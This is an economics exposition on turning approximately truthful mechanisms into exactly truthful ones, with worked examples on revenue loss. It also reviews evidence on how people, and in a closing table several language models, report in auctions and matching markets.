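A designer who doesn't trust participants to pass up a small gain from lying can change the mechanism to remove the gain. This is easy when a type is a single number and the chance of winning never falls as the report rises, because the designer can keep the allocation rule and take the payments from Myerson's formula. For example, under the earlier rounding rule, where any report of 35 or more wins the object for 30, the seller can charge 35 instead. The buyer then gains nothing by lying, and the seller earns 5 more from each sale.

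Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* that an optimal single-item auction computed for values rounded down to a grid is already exactly truthful, because the lowest winning report is a grid value and equals the price.

With several items there is no such formula, and removing the gain usually costs revenue, welfare or both.

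### One buyer and a discount

A mechanism for a single buyer is a menu in which each report leads to an option, consisting of an outcome and a price. The seller could make the mechanism truthful by giving each reported type the option it likes best, but this can move a buyer to a much cheaper option for only a slight gain.

In the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues, 99 of 100 equally likely types buy option A for 1 and the last buys option B for 10. Suppose the last type values A at 1.1 instead of 1.5. If everyone reports honestly, average revenue is (99 + 10)/100 = 1.09. Only the last type can gain by lying, and it gains only 0.1. But if the seller lets everyone choose an option, the last type takes A and average revenue falls to 1.

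A remedy credited to the computer scientist Noam Nisan is to discount every price by the same fraction $\eta$ before letting the buyer choose. A percentage discount takes more off expensive options, so it pushes buyers towards them. Suppose that type $t$ was meant to pay $p(t)$, and that after the discount it prefers the option meant for type $s$. In the original mechanism $t$ could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by lying, so

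$$v(x(t),t)-p(t)\;\ge\;v(x(s),t)-p(s)-\varepsilon.$$

Because $t$ chooses the other option at the discounted prices,

$$v(x(s),t)-(1-\eta)p(s)\;\ge\;v(x(t),t)-(1-\eta)p(t).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the values and leaves $p(s)\ge p(t)-\varepsilon/\eta$. No type moves to an option that was more than $\varepsilon/\eta$ cheaper. If the original mechanism earned $R$ on honest reports, the new one therefore earns at least

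$$(1-\eta)\left(R-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right).$$

With $\eta=\sqrt\varepsilon$, the guarantee is $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)(R-\sqrt\varepsilon)$, a loss of about $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+R)$. The guarantee is largest at a discount of $\eta=\sqrt{\varepsilon/R}$, where it equals $(\sqrt R-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2$. Everyone who was willing to take part before is still willing, since every old option remains available at a lower price.

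The guaranteed revenue can be far below what the seller can actually earn. In the example, the guarantee is only 0.53, compared with the original revenue of 1.09. But the discount only has to close a gap of 0.1 between two options whose prices differ by 9, so $\eta=1/90$ is enough, and the seller then earns 1.078.

The bound is pessimistic partly because it uses the worst type's gain as $\varepsilon$. The derivation holds for each type separately with that type's own gain, so averaging over types lets us replace $\varepsilon$ in the revenue bound with the expected interim regret. Here that is 0.001, which raises the guarantee to 1.02. Expected regret is therefore enough to bound the revenue lost in the conversion, even though it is a poor guide to how much any one participant could gain by misreporting.

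Gonczarowski and Weinberg trace the argument to a 2005 paper by Maria-Florina Balcan and others, who used it while shortening menus and credited it to Nisan. Balseiro and colleagues suspect that the argument loses more revenue than necessary for some mechanisms and distributions.

The operator can apply the discount knowing only the menu, without a prior. But in a learned auction with a continuum of reports, the operator has to find the buyer's favourite option among infinitely many, and the same search makes regret hard to measure. If the search misses the best option, the repaired mechanism is still only nearly truthful.

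### Why several participants need a different method

With more than one participant, the operator can't simply replace each report with the one that suits its sender best. Under the split-the-difference plan, a weak seller does best when reported as strong if the buyer is honest, and the same is true of a weak buyer if the seller is honest. An operator who made both replacements would always enter 80 for the seller and 20 for the buyer, and the two would never trade. Each replacement is best for its trader only if the other trader's reports follow the prior, and they no longer do once the operator replaces those too.

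*On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) explains why discounts alone fail with several bidders. A bidder who switches to a more expensive option changes what the other bidders pay and what they gain from lying, so the mechanism can lose both revenue and truthfulness.

A nearly truthful mechanism can be made exactly truthful by replacing reports without changing how often each type appears. Bei and Huang, in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, do this with an imaginary market for each participant. Let $w(s,t)$ be the average value of the outcome to a participant of type $s$ whom the operator enters as type $t$, when the others' types follow the prior. In the market, each type $s$ is a buyer who wants an amount equal to its probability $f(s)$, and each type $t$ is also a product with supply $f(t)$. The operator finds the amounts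 $x(s,t)$ of product $t$ for buyer $s$ that give the highest total value, and prices at which every buyer gets only the products they like best. A participant who reports $s$ then enters the original mechanism as $t$ with probability $x(s,t)/f(s)$ and pays the price of $t$ on average.

If participants are honest, type $t$ enters with probability

$$\sum_s f(s)\,\frac{x(s,t)}{f(s)}=\sum_s x(s,t)=f(t),$$

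exactly as before. The other participants notice no difference, so the operator can treat each participant's market separately. Welfare can't fall, because leaving all the reports alone is one of the possible assignments.

Bei and Huang's method uses only the original mechanism's allocation rule, so it doesn't guarantee any of the original revenue. In the 100-type example, the last type prefers B and the others prefer A even when both are free. Every type therefore reports truthfully at prices of zero, and the seller loses the entire revenue of 1.09. A variant of the method guarantees revenue of at least order $W/\log(1/\delta)$, where $W$ is the original welfare and $\delta$ is the probability of the rarest type. A truthful mechanism can't do better in general. If a single buyer's value is $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, for $k$ up to $\log_2(1/\delta)$, the object is worth $\log_2(1/\delta)$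 on average, but the expected revenue is less than 2 at any price.

### Replicas and surrogates

Daskalakis and Weinberg combined this idea with the discount to protect revenue. The operator does the following for each participant $i$.

1. Draw $r-1$ types from $i$'s prior and add the type that $i$ reported. These $r$ types are the *replicas*.
2. Draw another $r$ types from the same prior. These are the *surrogates*.
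3. For every replica $a$ and surrogate $b$, compute what type $a$ would expect from reporting $b$ if all payments were cut by the fraction $\eta$:

$$w(a,b)=\mathbb E\big[v_i(x(b,t_{-i}),a)\big]-(1-\eta)\,\mathbb E\big[p_i(b,t_{-i})\big].$$

4. Match replicas with surrogates so that the total of these weights is as high as possible, and charge $i$ the amount by which $i$'s presence lowers the other replicas' total.
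5. Let the surrogates play the original mechanism with discounted payments. Participant $i$ gets what their surrogate wins and pays what it owes.

If the matching leaves $i$'s replica out, $i$ gets nothing and pays nothing. The operator still enters one of the leftover surrogates at random, so nothing changes for the others.

Step 4 is a Clarke–Groves auction with surrogates for sale, so participants do best to report their type honestly. An honest participant's type is drawn from the prior, as are the other replicas, so it is equally likely to be any of the $r$ replicas. Since the matching and the random leftovers together pair replicas with surrogates one to one, the participant is equally likely to end up with each surrogate. The operator drew the surrogates from the prior, so the type of the participant's surrogate also follows the prior. This makes the weights in step 3 correct, since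 they assume that the others' types follow the prior.

A short calculation shows why revenue survives. Suppose the replicas and the surrogates contain the same types in the same numbers, which is nearly true if $r$ is large. One possible matching pairs every replica with a surrogate of its own type, and the best matching has at least that total weight. At the original prices, no replica gains more than $\varepsilon$ from a surrogate of another type, so the best matching can gain at most $r\varepsilon$ this way. The rest of any matching's total weight is the discount, which equals $\eta$ times the payments of the matched surrogates. It follows that

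$$\sum_{\text{matched}}p(b)\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{all}}p(b)-\frac{r\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

As with one buyer, the average payment per participant falls by at most $\varepsilon/\eta$ before the discount. With $n$ participants, the total loss is at most $\eta R+n\varepsilon/\eta$ plus sampling error, which Conitzer and colleagues write as $\eta R+O(n\varepsilon/\eta)$. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt\varepsilon R+O(n\sqrt\varepsilon)$. As before, the bound can use the average gain from misreporting instead of the worst-case gain, because the replicas are a random sample of types.

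Daskalakis and Weinberg also allow the surrogates to come from a rounded version of the prior, so that one conversion removes the incentives left by a coarse grid as well. If rounding lowers each value by at most $\delta$ and the auction can sell at most $T$ items, the converted auction earns at least

$$(1-\eta)R-\frac{\varepsilon+2\delta}{\eta}\,T.$$

Their auctions can handle bidders with limited budgets, but the conversion can't, because it may require a bidder to pay for a surrogate on top of the original payments.

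### Doing it in reasonable time

Each weight in step 3 is an average over all the other participants' types. With ten participants who have 100 types each, that average covers $100^9=10^{18}$ cases. Estimating the weights from samples would avoid this computation, but Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2020) show in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* that even a tiny estimation error can ruin exact truthfulness. This is because the payments in step 4 work only if the operator maximises the true total weight.

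One of their examples has one replica and one surrogate, and the pair has a small positive weight, say 0.001. Every sample of the weight might be 0.001, or the weight might be the average of a gain of 1, which occurs with probability 0.002, and a tiny loss otherwise. In the second case, 82% of the time, 100 samples contain no gain, so the estimated weight is negative and the operator wrongly leaves the pair unmatched. The two cases have the same true weight but very different chances of a match.

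Cai and colleagues use a *Bernoulli factory* instead of estimating the weights. This procedure takes a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of heads and simulates a coin whose probability of heads is some function of $p$. For example, flipping the coin twice and reporting heads only if both flips land heads simulates a coin with probability exactly $p^2$, without learning $p$. Shaddin Dughmi and others had already used such procedures to preserve welfare, but their matching always pairs every replica with a surrogate, which can destroy revenue once the weights include payments and some become negative.

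Suppose a buyer values an object at 1 with probability 0.9999 and at 0 otherwise, and the seller charges 1. This mechanism is already truthful and earns 0.9999 in expectation. With 100 surrogates, there is a 99% chance that all of them have value 1. A forced matching would then give a buyer with value 0 a surrogate who buys at 1, and the seller would have to refund the payment or the buyer would stay away. But then a buyer with value 1 could report 0 and get the object almost for free. To prevent this, the seller can't charge honest high-value buyers more than about 0.01, which eliminates nearly all the revenue.

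The matching procedure of Cai and colleagues therefore limits how negative any replica's expected weight can be while keeping the total close to the maximum. The conversion needs only samples of types and the ability to run the original mechanism. With values between 0 and 1, it loses $O(n\sqrt\varepsilon)$ of revenue, and its running time is polynomial in the total number of types and $1/\varepsilon$. It applies wherever the operator can leave a participant out without affecting what the others get, as in an auction where an item can stay unsold. For other settings, such as a decision to build one common drainage system, Cai and colleagues give a second conversion that requires the full type distributions and loses $O(nm\varepsilon)$ if each participant has at most $m$ types.

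### Swapping outcomes and cutting payments

Matching can lower welfare because it may leave a participant with nothing. Conitzer and colleagues designed a conversion that never lowers welfare. For each participant, the operator draws a graph with one point per type and an arrow from type $s$ to type $t$ if $s$ likes $t$'s outcome and payment at least as much as its own. The arrow's weight is what type $s$ would gain by reporting $t$, so all arrows have weight zero if the mechanism is truthful.

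First suppose the types are equally likely. If some arrows form a cycle and at least one of them has positive weight, each type in the cycle gets the outcome and payment of the type its arrow points to. For instance, if football fans receive opera tickets and opera fans receive football tickets at the same price, the two types swap. Nobody in the cycle is worse off and somebody is better off, so welfare rises. Revenue doesn't change because the mechanism collects the same payments.

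Once no such cycles remain, the operator picks a type that can gain by lying and that no other type strictly envies, and cuts its payment. The lower payment might tempt other types to pose as this one, so the operator also cuts the payment of every type with a path of arrows leading to it by the same amount. The operator stops cutting when one of the type's temptations disappears or when another type becomes indifferent between telling the truth and posing as a type whose payment was cut. If that creates a new cycle, the operator goes back to swapping. Removing one type's temptation lowers each payment by at most $\varepsilon$, so with $m$ types the total loss is at most $m\varepsilon$.

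If the types have unequal probabilities, the operator swaps only part of the time. When the rarest type in a cycle has probability $f(k)$, type $j$ takes its neighbour's outcome with probability $f(k)/f(j)$ and otherwise keeps its own, so each type's outcome is handed out as often as before. Bei and Huang impose the same condition on their replacements, and it again lets the operator treat several participants one at a time, using interim averages. The total loss across participants is at most $\varepsilon$ times the total number of types. Since the mix of outcomes stays the same, a company that sells goods through the mechanism can also keep its stocking plans.

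In the 100-type example, the last type can gain 0.1 by taking A, and no other type envies it. Cutting its payment from 10 to 9.90 removes that gain and lowers average revenue by 0.1/100 = 0.001.

| Conversion | Revenue left, out of 1.09 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Type graph | 1.089 | 0.001 |
| Replica-surrogate matching | at most 1.078 | at least 0.012 |
| Fractional assignment | 0 | 1.09 |

Matching does worse because it gives all 100 types a discount to influence one of them. If $\eta$ is below 1/90, the discount is too small, so the last type gets a surrogate that buys A and the seller loses about 0.09.

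The general bound is much weaker than this result. With $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows a loss of 10, more than the mechanism ever earned. Conitzer and colleagues give a sharper bound for equally likely types when the menu is short. With $C$ different options, the loss is at most $C\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 here.

The same two steps make the split-the-difference plan truthful. A weak trader gains 15 by claiming to be strong, so the mediator pays weak sellers 15 more on average and charges weak buyers 15 less. All the worthwhile trades still happen, and the surplus stays at 35. Each trader is weak half the time, so the mediator puts in 15 dollars per meeting on average. The cheapest way to get all these trades costs only 5. The conversion costs more because it never takes money away from a trader, so strong traders keep the 5 they each expect. If they gave it up, weak traders would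 need only 10 more, rather than 15, to stay honest. A mediator with no money can't use the conversion and can get only the second-best surplus of 33.33.

### When no conversion is cheap

Conitzer and colleagues prove that their loss is the smallest possible, up to a constant factor, for any conversion that never lowers welfare. Their example has $m$ equally likely types and $m$ options. Type $j$ values option $j$ at $j\varepsilon$ and pays exactly that. Option $j-1$ costs $\varepsilon$ less, and suppose type $j$ values it only slightly less than option $j$. (In the published example the two values are equal, but then the designer could give both type 1 and type 2 option 1 without losing welfare, which the proof has to rule out.) Preserving welfare then requires giving type $j$ option $j$, so only payments can change.

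Type 1 already pays all that its option is worth, so its payment can't rise. The price of option 2 has to fall to about $\varepsilon$ to keep type 2 from posing as type 1. Type 3 would then prefer option 2, so the price of option 3 has to fall to about $\varepsilon$ as well, and the same argument applies to each higher type. With 100 types and $\varepsilon=0.01$, revenue drops from 0.505 to about 0.01.

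The entire loss comes from requiring that welfare not fall at all. If the seller keeps the prices unchanged and lets buyers choose, every type except the first moves down one option and pays 0.01 less. The seller then loses 0.0099, and welfare falls by only a tiny amount.

The same caveat applies to an impossibility result about expected ex post regret. When types are equally likely, the type-graph method still works if only the average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Conitzer and colleagues show that this fails when the probabilities are unequal. They use the mechanism described earlier, again with the small change to the values, in which one type has probability $\varepsilon/(2m)$ and could gain $m$ by misreporting. With $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mechanism earns about 50.26. Making this type, which accounts for one participant in 20,000, truthful without changing any outcome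 sets off the same chain of price cuts, and revenue falls to about 0.01. If welfare is allowed to fall, Nisan's discount guarantees revenue of 48.85, because its loss depends only on the average gain.

*On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) extends this kind of repair to $n$ participants with independent types. It starts with a mechanism in which a type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting only with probability $q$. At a small cost in revenue, it converts this into a mechanism in which no type can gain more than order $\varepsilon+nqH$, where $H$ bounds the values. For the mechanism with one tempted participant in 20,000, $nqH$ is only about 0.005.

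Two obstacles remain even if the designer gives up on preserving welfare. One arises when participants' values depend on each other's information. Suppose there are two items, and only agent 1 knows which is better. Agent 1 values the better item at $1+\varepsilon$ and the other at 1. Agent 2 values the better item at 2 and the other at nothing. A seller can ask agent 1 which item is better, sell that one to agent 2 for 2, and sell the other to agent 1 for 1, earning 3 in total. Agent 1 can gain only $\varepsilon$ by lying. But agent 1 has this incentive whichever item is better, and any payment that discourages one answer makes the other more attractive. Agent 1's two types therefore form a cycle in the type graph, and swapping their outcomes would give agent 1 the better item and leave agent 2 with the worthless one. Conitzer and colleagues show that every exactly truthful mechanism earns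 at most $2.5+\varepsilon/2$, so the seller loses about 0.5 in revenue however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The other obstacle arises when the converted mechanism must be DSIC. With two bidders, two items and values equally likely to be 1 or 2, an ε-BIC auction earns $3.1875+\varepsilon/16$, while the best DSIC auction earns 3.125. The gap stays at least 0.0625 however small $\varepsilon$ is, because even an exactly BIC auction can earn 0.0625 more than the best DSIC auction.

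In 2021 Conitzer and colleagues left open whether any conversion works for correlated types when each participant's value depends only on their own type. They also asked whether a conversion can preserve welfare using only samples and runs of the original mechanism, since their own conversion needs the exact interim allocation and payment for every type.

### Converting computed and learned auctions

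The conversions differ in what the operator has to know, and this often decides which one is usable.

| Conversion | What the operator needs | Welfare | Bound on the revenue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted menu, one buyer | The menu | Can fall | About $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+R)$ |
| Fractional assignment | Exact interim value of every report to every type | Kept | None |
| Replica-surrogate matching | Exact interim values and payments, samples of types | Can fall | $\eta R+O(n\varepsilon/\eta)$ |
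| Matching with Bernoulli factories | Samples of types, runs of the mechanism | Can fall | $O(n\sqrt\varepsilon)$ |
| Type graph | Exact interim allocation and payment for every type | Kept | $\varepsilon$ times the total number of types |

Fractional assignment is only approximately truthful when the values are estimated. Bei and Huang prove that if the estimates are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the resulting mechanism is $4\varepsilon$-BIC. All the methods except the discounted menu also depend on the prior, so an operator who gets the prior wrong may end up with another nearly truthful mechanism.

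The operator doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$ for the discount and the matching to make the mechanism truthful. A wrong estimate of $\varepsilon$ leads only to a badly chosen discount and lower revenue. This is useful when regret estimates are unreliable, as they were for several learned auctions.

The number of types is the main practical obstacle. For the ten-item bidder with 9.8 million types, the type-graph bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below one ten-millionth of the revenue. The matching bound doesn't grow with the number of types, but the work of running the matching does. Gonczarowski and Weinberg note that with more than one bidder, the matching takes a number of samples exponential in the number of items. They asked in 2018 whether polynomially many samples could suffice when the item values are independent. Cai and colleagues' conversion is polynomial in the number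 of types, which still grows exponentially with the number of items.

A conversion can be useful even if nobody runs it. Gonczarowski and Weinberg use its existence only to prove that the best ε-BIC auction earns little more than the best BIC one. The same bound gives a reviewer a quick check on a learned auction. The RegretNet auction that You and colleagues tested with two bidders and two items earned 0.878, with a regret of 0.00026. Ignoring sampling error, matching with the best discount guarantees

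$$\big(\sqrt{0.878}-\sqrt{2\times0.00026}\,\big)^2\approx0.836.$$

The converted auction might earn more than this guarantee. But the best known DSIC auction for the same setting already earns 0.876, so the guarantee alone gives a seller who wants exact truthfulness no reason to convert the network instead of using that auction.

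## What a small bound on the gain does and does not guarantee

The trading example shows the risk when a designer decides that a gain from lying is too small to be worth removing. In Myerson's notation, the second-best plan has $y=20$ and $q=5/6$, so it blocks one in six trades between a weak and a strong trader. Suppose the mediator keeps $y=20$ but sets $q=1$, so these trades always happen, at 20 if the seller is weak and at 80 if the buyer is weak. Two weak traders still trade at 50.

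If everyone is honest, every worthwhile trade happens and the surplus is 35, which is 1.67 more than the second best of 33.33. An honest weak seller expects $\tfrac12\cdot20+\tfrac12\cdot50=35$, and one who claims to be strong expects $\tfrac12\cdot80=40$. The weak buyer faces the same payoffs. Strong traders earn nothing from honesty and would lose money by claiming to be weak. The plan is therefore 5-BIC, and the gain from lying is a third of what it is under split-the-difference.

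### When traders take the gain

Suppose a weak seller expects the buyer to admit weakness with probability $h$. The seller earns $20(1-h)+50h=20+30h$ by being honest and $80h$ by claiming to be strong. These are equal when $h=0.4$. Buyers are weak half the time, so in the symmetric equilibrium weak traders are honest with probability 0.8.

Two weak traders meet a quarter of the time and fail to trade only if both lie, so they trade with probability $1-0.2^2=0.96$. Half the time exactly one trader is weak, and then they trade with probability 0.8. The surplus is

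$$\tfrac14\cdot0.96\cdot100+\tfrac12\cdot0.8\cdot20=24+8=32.$$

The surplus in this equilibrium is 32, compared with 35 if both traders were honest and 33.33 at the second best. In two other equilibria, one trader always claims to be strong and the other is honest, and the surplus is only 30. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium has a surplus above 33.33. The mediator can therefore reach 35 only if weak traders forgo the five dollars they would gain by claiming to be strong.

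A smaller gain from lying doesn't remove the problem. With $y=20$, a plan in which weak traders gain $\varepsilon$ by lying has $q=(25+\varepsilon)/30$. If traders are honest, the plan's surplus is $33.33+\varepsilon/3$, the most any $\varepsilon$-BIC plan can yield without outside money. But in the symmetric equilibrium, the surplus is $32q^2/(2q-1)$, which falls as $q$ rises from 5/6 to 1.

| Gain from lying | $q$ | Surplus if traders are honest | Surplus in the symmetric equilibrium |
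|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 33.67 | 32.78 |
| 2.50 | 0.917 | 34.17 | 32.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 35.00 | 32.00 |

When the permitted gain is small, each dollar of it raises surplus by 33 cents if traders ignore it and lowers surplus by about 67 cents if they respond fully. Partial responses have effects between these two. If weak traders lie with probability $\lambda$, the surplus at $q=1$ is $35-10\lambda-25\lambda^2$, which stays above the second best as long as $\lambda$ is below about 13%.

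### How much a designer can earn if buyers forgo small gains

Balseiro and colleagues asked how much extra a seller with one object could earn from a single buyer who does forgo gains of up to $\varepsilon$. With an exactly optimising buyer, the seller can do no better than post the price $p^*$ that maximises $R(p)=p\,(1-F(p))$, the price times the chance that the buyer accepts it. With the more tolerant buyer, the extra revenue depends on how fast $R$ falls as the price moves away from $p^*$. They describe this with a number $\alpha>1$:

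$$R(p^*)-R(p)\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times|p-p^*|^{\alpha}.$$

The extra revenue is then of order $\varepsilon^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor that they could not rule out.

| Shape of $R$ near its peak | $\alpha$ | Order of the extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp point | close to 1 | close to $\varepsilon$ |
| Smooth hill, as with uniform or exponential values | 2 | $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ |
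| Almost flat | very large | close to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ |

Nisan's discount argument bounds the extra revenue by order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ for every distribution, so the new result is tighter except in the limit of a flat peak. In the smooth case, a tolerance of 0.001 allows extra revenue of order 0.01. By contrast, the extra surplus in the trading example was only $\varepsilon/3$. The designer there relaxes a few inequalities, whereas a continuum of types has infinitely many, and relaxing all of them at once can have an effect more than proportional to $\varepsilon$.

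The seller needs randomisation to gain more than an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The best deterministic mechanism has a "hard floor" $r$ and a "soft floor" $r+\varepsilon$. A buyer who reports less than $r$ gets nothing, one who reports between the floors pays the report, and one who reports more pays $r+\varepsilon$. Any buyer with a value above $r$ would do best to report $r$, but pays at most $\varepsilon$ more by reporting honestly. The seller's extra revenue is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. Some advertising platforms have used such floors to earn more from buyers with high values.

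With randomisation, the seller can overcharge by much more than $\varepsilon$ without any buyer gaining more than $\varepsilon$ by lying. Suppose the seller offers the object in small increments of probability, spread over values from $p^*-\delta$ to $p^*+\delta$. An honest buyer buys every increment up to the one for their own value, and each increment costs $\mu$ more per unit of probability than its value to the type it is meant for. A buyer with value $v$ is glad to have the increments meant for values below $v-\mu$ and regrets only the last few. These make up a share $\mu/(2\delta)$ of the object and cost on average $\mu/2$ too much, so honesty costs the buyer

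$$\frac{\mu}{2\delta}\cdot\frac{\mu}{2}=\frac{\mu^2}{4\delta}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\delta=\mu^2/(4\varepsilon)$. Buyers with values above the whole range buy every increment and pay about $\mu$ more in total than the best posted price $p^*$. But most increments are priced away from $p^*$, which loses revenue of order $\delta^\alpha$. The gain of order $\mu$ and the loss of order $(\mu^2/\varepsilon)^\alpha$ balance when $\mu$ is of order $\varepsilon^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}$. With a single price there are no increments, so an honest buyer pays the whole overcharge and $\mu$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$.

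To prove that no mechanism does better, Balseiro and colleagues keep only the honesty constraints that stop each type from posing as one particular lower type. If that type is always a distance $g$ lower, getting from the highest value to the lowest takes about $1/g$ steps. Each step lets the seller collect up to $\varepsilon$ extra, and ignoring the other lies loosens the bound by about $2g$. The best fixed distance, $g=\sqrt\varepsilon$, only reproduces Nisan's ceiling. Making the distance smaller near $p^*$ and larger elsewhere gives the sharper bound. They did not find the exact optimal mechanism, but they proved that it randomises whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive.

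Their formulas can be worked out for values uniform between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.001$. The last column applies if the buyer chooses the best report.

| Mechanism | Revenue if the buyer is honest | Revenue if the buyer takes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 1/2 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Hard and soft floors | 0.2505 | 0.2500 |
| Randomised increments | about 0.258 | about 0.247 |

The floors add 0.2% to revenue and risk almost none of it. The randomised mechanism adds 3%, but a buyer who misreports for a gain of at most 0.001 leaves the seller with about 1% less than a plain posted price would earn. All three mechanisms are 0.001-BIC, so a seller cannot tell from the bound alone how much revenue depends on the buyer passing up such gains.

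### The dispute over small gains

The usual argument for approximate incentive compatibility is that a good lie takes more effort than it is worth. Balseiro and colleagues add that buyers may lack the computing power or experience to find the best response, so they accept one that is nearly as good. In the plan with $q=1$, suppose lying takes a weak trader effort worth $c$ dollars. If $c$ exceeds 5, nobody lies and the surplus really is 35. If $c$ is smaller, weak traders lie with probability $(5-c)/25$, and the surplus net of the effort spent on lying is $32+0.6c$, which exceeds 33.33 only if $c$ is more than about 2.22.

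Song objects that most of this literature assumes that people forgo small gains, without explaining why rational participants would settle for an approximately optimal choice. Song's explanation is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to judge each report by the worst odds one considers possible.

In the plan with $q=1$, suppose a weak seller thinks the chance of facing a weak buyer could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and judges each report by its worst case. Honesty earns at least $20+30\cdot0.4=32$, and claiming to be strong earns at least $80\cdot0.4=32$. With any wider range, honesty is strictly better. Uncertainty of ten percentage points either way removes the gain of 5 that lying offers at even odds. If weak buyers are equally unsure and reason the same way, honesty is an exact equilibrium, and the mediator reaches the first best of 35 without outside money. The second best of 33.33 applies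 only to traders who are certain of the odds.

The effect is stronger with Song's payments, which expose only liars to this uncertainty. In an auction, an honest bidder of type $v$ gets $U(v)$ whatever the others report, while one who reports $r$ gets $U(r)$, plus $v-r$ if they win. A bidder who understates their value hopes to win, so their worst case is a low chance of winning, while one who overstates it hopes to lose, so their worst case is a high chance. If the chance could be up to $\delta$ higher or lower than the bidder's best estimate, either lie looks worse by $\delta\,|v-r|$. For a lie of 10 dollars and a $\delta$ of 0.05, that is 50 cents. Because this penalty grows with the size of the lie, Song's result covers gains proportional to the lie but not a fixed gain from a tiny lie. Song adds that a planner can create ambiguity deliberately, whereas lying costs are harder to measure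 or generate.

The main argument against relying on a small bound is that people learn. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a participant may find a reliably profitable lie through repeated interactions, even if each gain is small. How quickly this happens depends on what the participant knows. A weak seller in the plan with $q=1$ earns 20 or 50 from honest reports and 0 or 80 from lying. Profits vary so much that a seller who learns only from their own would need about 290 meetings with each report to distinguish the average difference of 5 from chance. A seller who has read the rules can calculate the difference in a minute, and a broker who handles many sales can combine their results. Experience also reduces ambiguity. After meeting about a hundred honest buyers, a seller can estimate the share of weak ones to within ten percentage points, and further records would narrow the range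 until lying looked better again.

A small gain for the liar can also mean a large loss for someone else. In the 100-type menu from the previous section, a buyer who switches options gains 0.1, while the seller loses 9. Conitzer and colleagues warn that such responses can undo the properties that led a designer to choose the mechanism. They add that strategic reports make it harder to measure welfare afterwards. In the symmetric equilibrium of the plan with $q=1$, each trader reports weakness 40% of the time. A mediator who believed these reports would calculate a surplus of $0.16\cdot100+0.48\cdot20=25.60$, but the true surplus is 32.

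Published results seldom show which effect dominates, because researchers usually compute the revenue and welfare of an untruthful mechanism as if every report were honest. Conitzer and colleagues also do this and leave performance under equilibrium reports to future work. The case for relying on a small gain is strongest when each person takes part once or twice and cannot easily learn the odds, and it is weak for a trading firm that uses the same mechanism every day.

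### How people report in exactly truthful mechanisms

Making the gain from lying exactly zero doesn't guarantee honest reports either. In a second-price auction, where bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, laboratory participants tend to bid more than their values. The evidence on matching is more extensive. In *deferred acceptance*, which many school systems use, students rank schools and apply to them in order. Each school tentatively holds the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Students cannot gain by misstating their ranking. Yet many do so, according to the experiments collected by Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*

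| Mechanism | Can an applicant gain by lying? | Share of people who report truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 45–55% in one study, about 72% in another, 30–70% in a review |
| Random serial dictatorship (applicants choose in random order) | No | 40% and 60% |
| Top trading cycles (applicants trade their priorities at schools) | No | 56–72% and 87–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 65–70% |

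The studies used different instructions and markets, so most rows are not directly comparable. But Cerrone and colleagues tested both versions of deferred acceptance in the same study. The efficiency-adjusted version cancels some applications that displace other students without helping the applicant. People can manipulate it, yet more of them were honest under it than under the exactly truthful version. This supports tolerating small gains, because many people evidently don't find the profitable lies. It also means that a designer can't assume people will report honestly because a mechanism has been proven truthful.

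These errors also occur outside the laboratory. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a study of the system that assigns new doctors to US hospitals, in which some applicants submitted rankings that could only hurt them, even though the stakes were high and the mechanism was well known.

The way a mechanism asks for a decision affects how people respond. In an ascending clock auction, each bidder only has to decide whether to stay as the price rises. It produces the same outcome as a second-price auction when bidders play well, but people make fewer mistakes in it. Shengwu Li called such a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that at any point where a bidder might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A bidder can see that they never lose by staying while the price is below their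 value, without considering what the others might do. In a sealed-bid auction, they have to compare an honest bid with the alternative separately for each possible set of rival bids.

Small errors may also persist in an exactly truthful auction, because a bidder who would not bother to lie for a few cents may not bother to correct a mistake that costs the same amount. Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 49 dollars, and one of them always bids 3.20 dollars below their value. The error matters only when the highest rival bid falls between that bidder's bid and their value, and the forgone profit is then at most 3.20 dollars. The expected loss is about 10 cents per auction, compared with an expected profit of about 4.08 dollars from bidding honestly.

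### Language models as bidders and applicants

In experiments published in 2026, Zhu and colleagues replaced the participants with language models. They used that auction, with three bidders and whole-dollar values from $0 to $49, and compared sealed bids with an ascending clock that rose by 50 cents at a time. They chose four older models because these still made enough mistakes to study.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, ascending clock |
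|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

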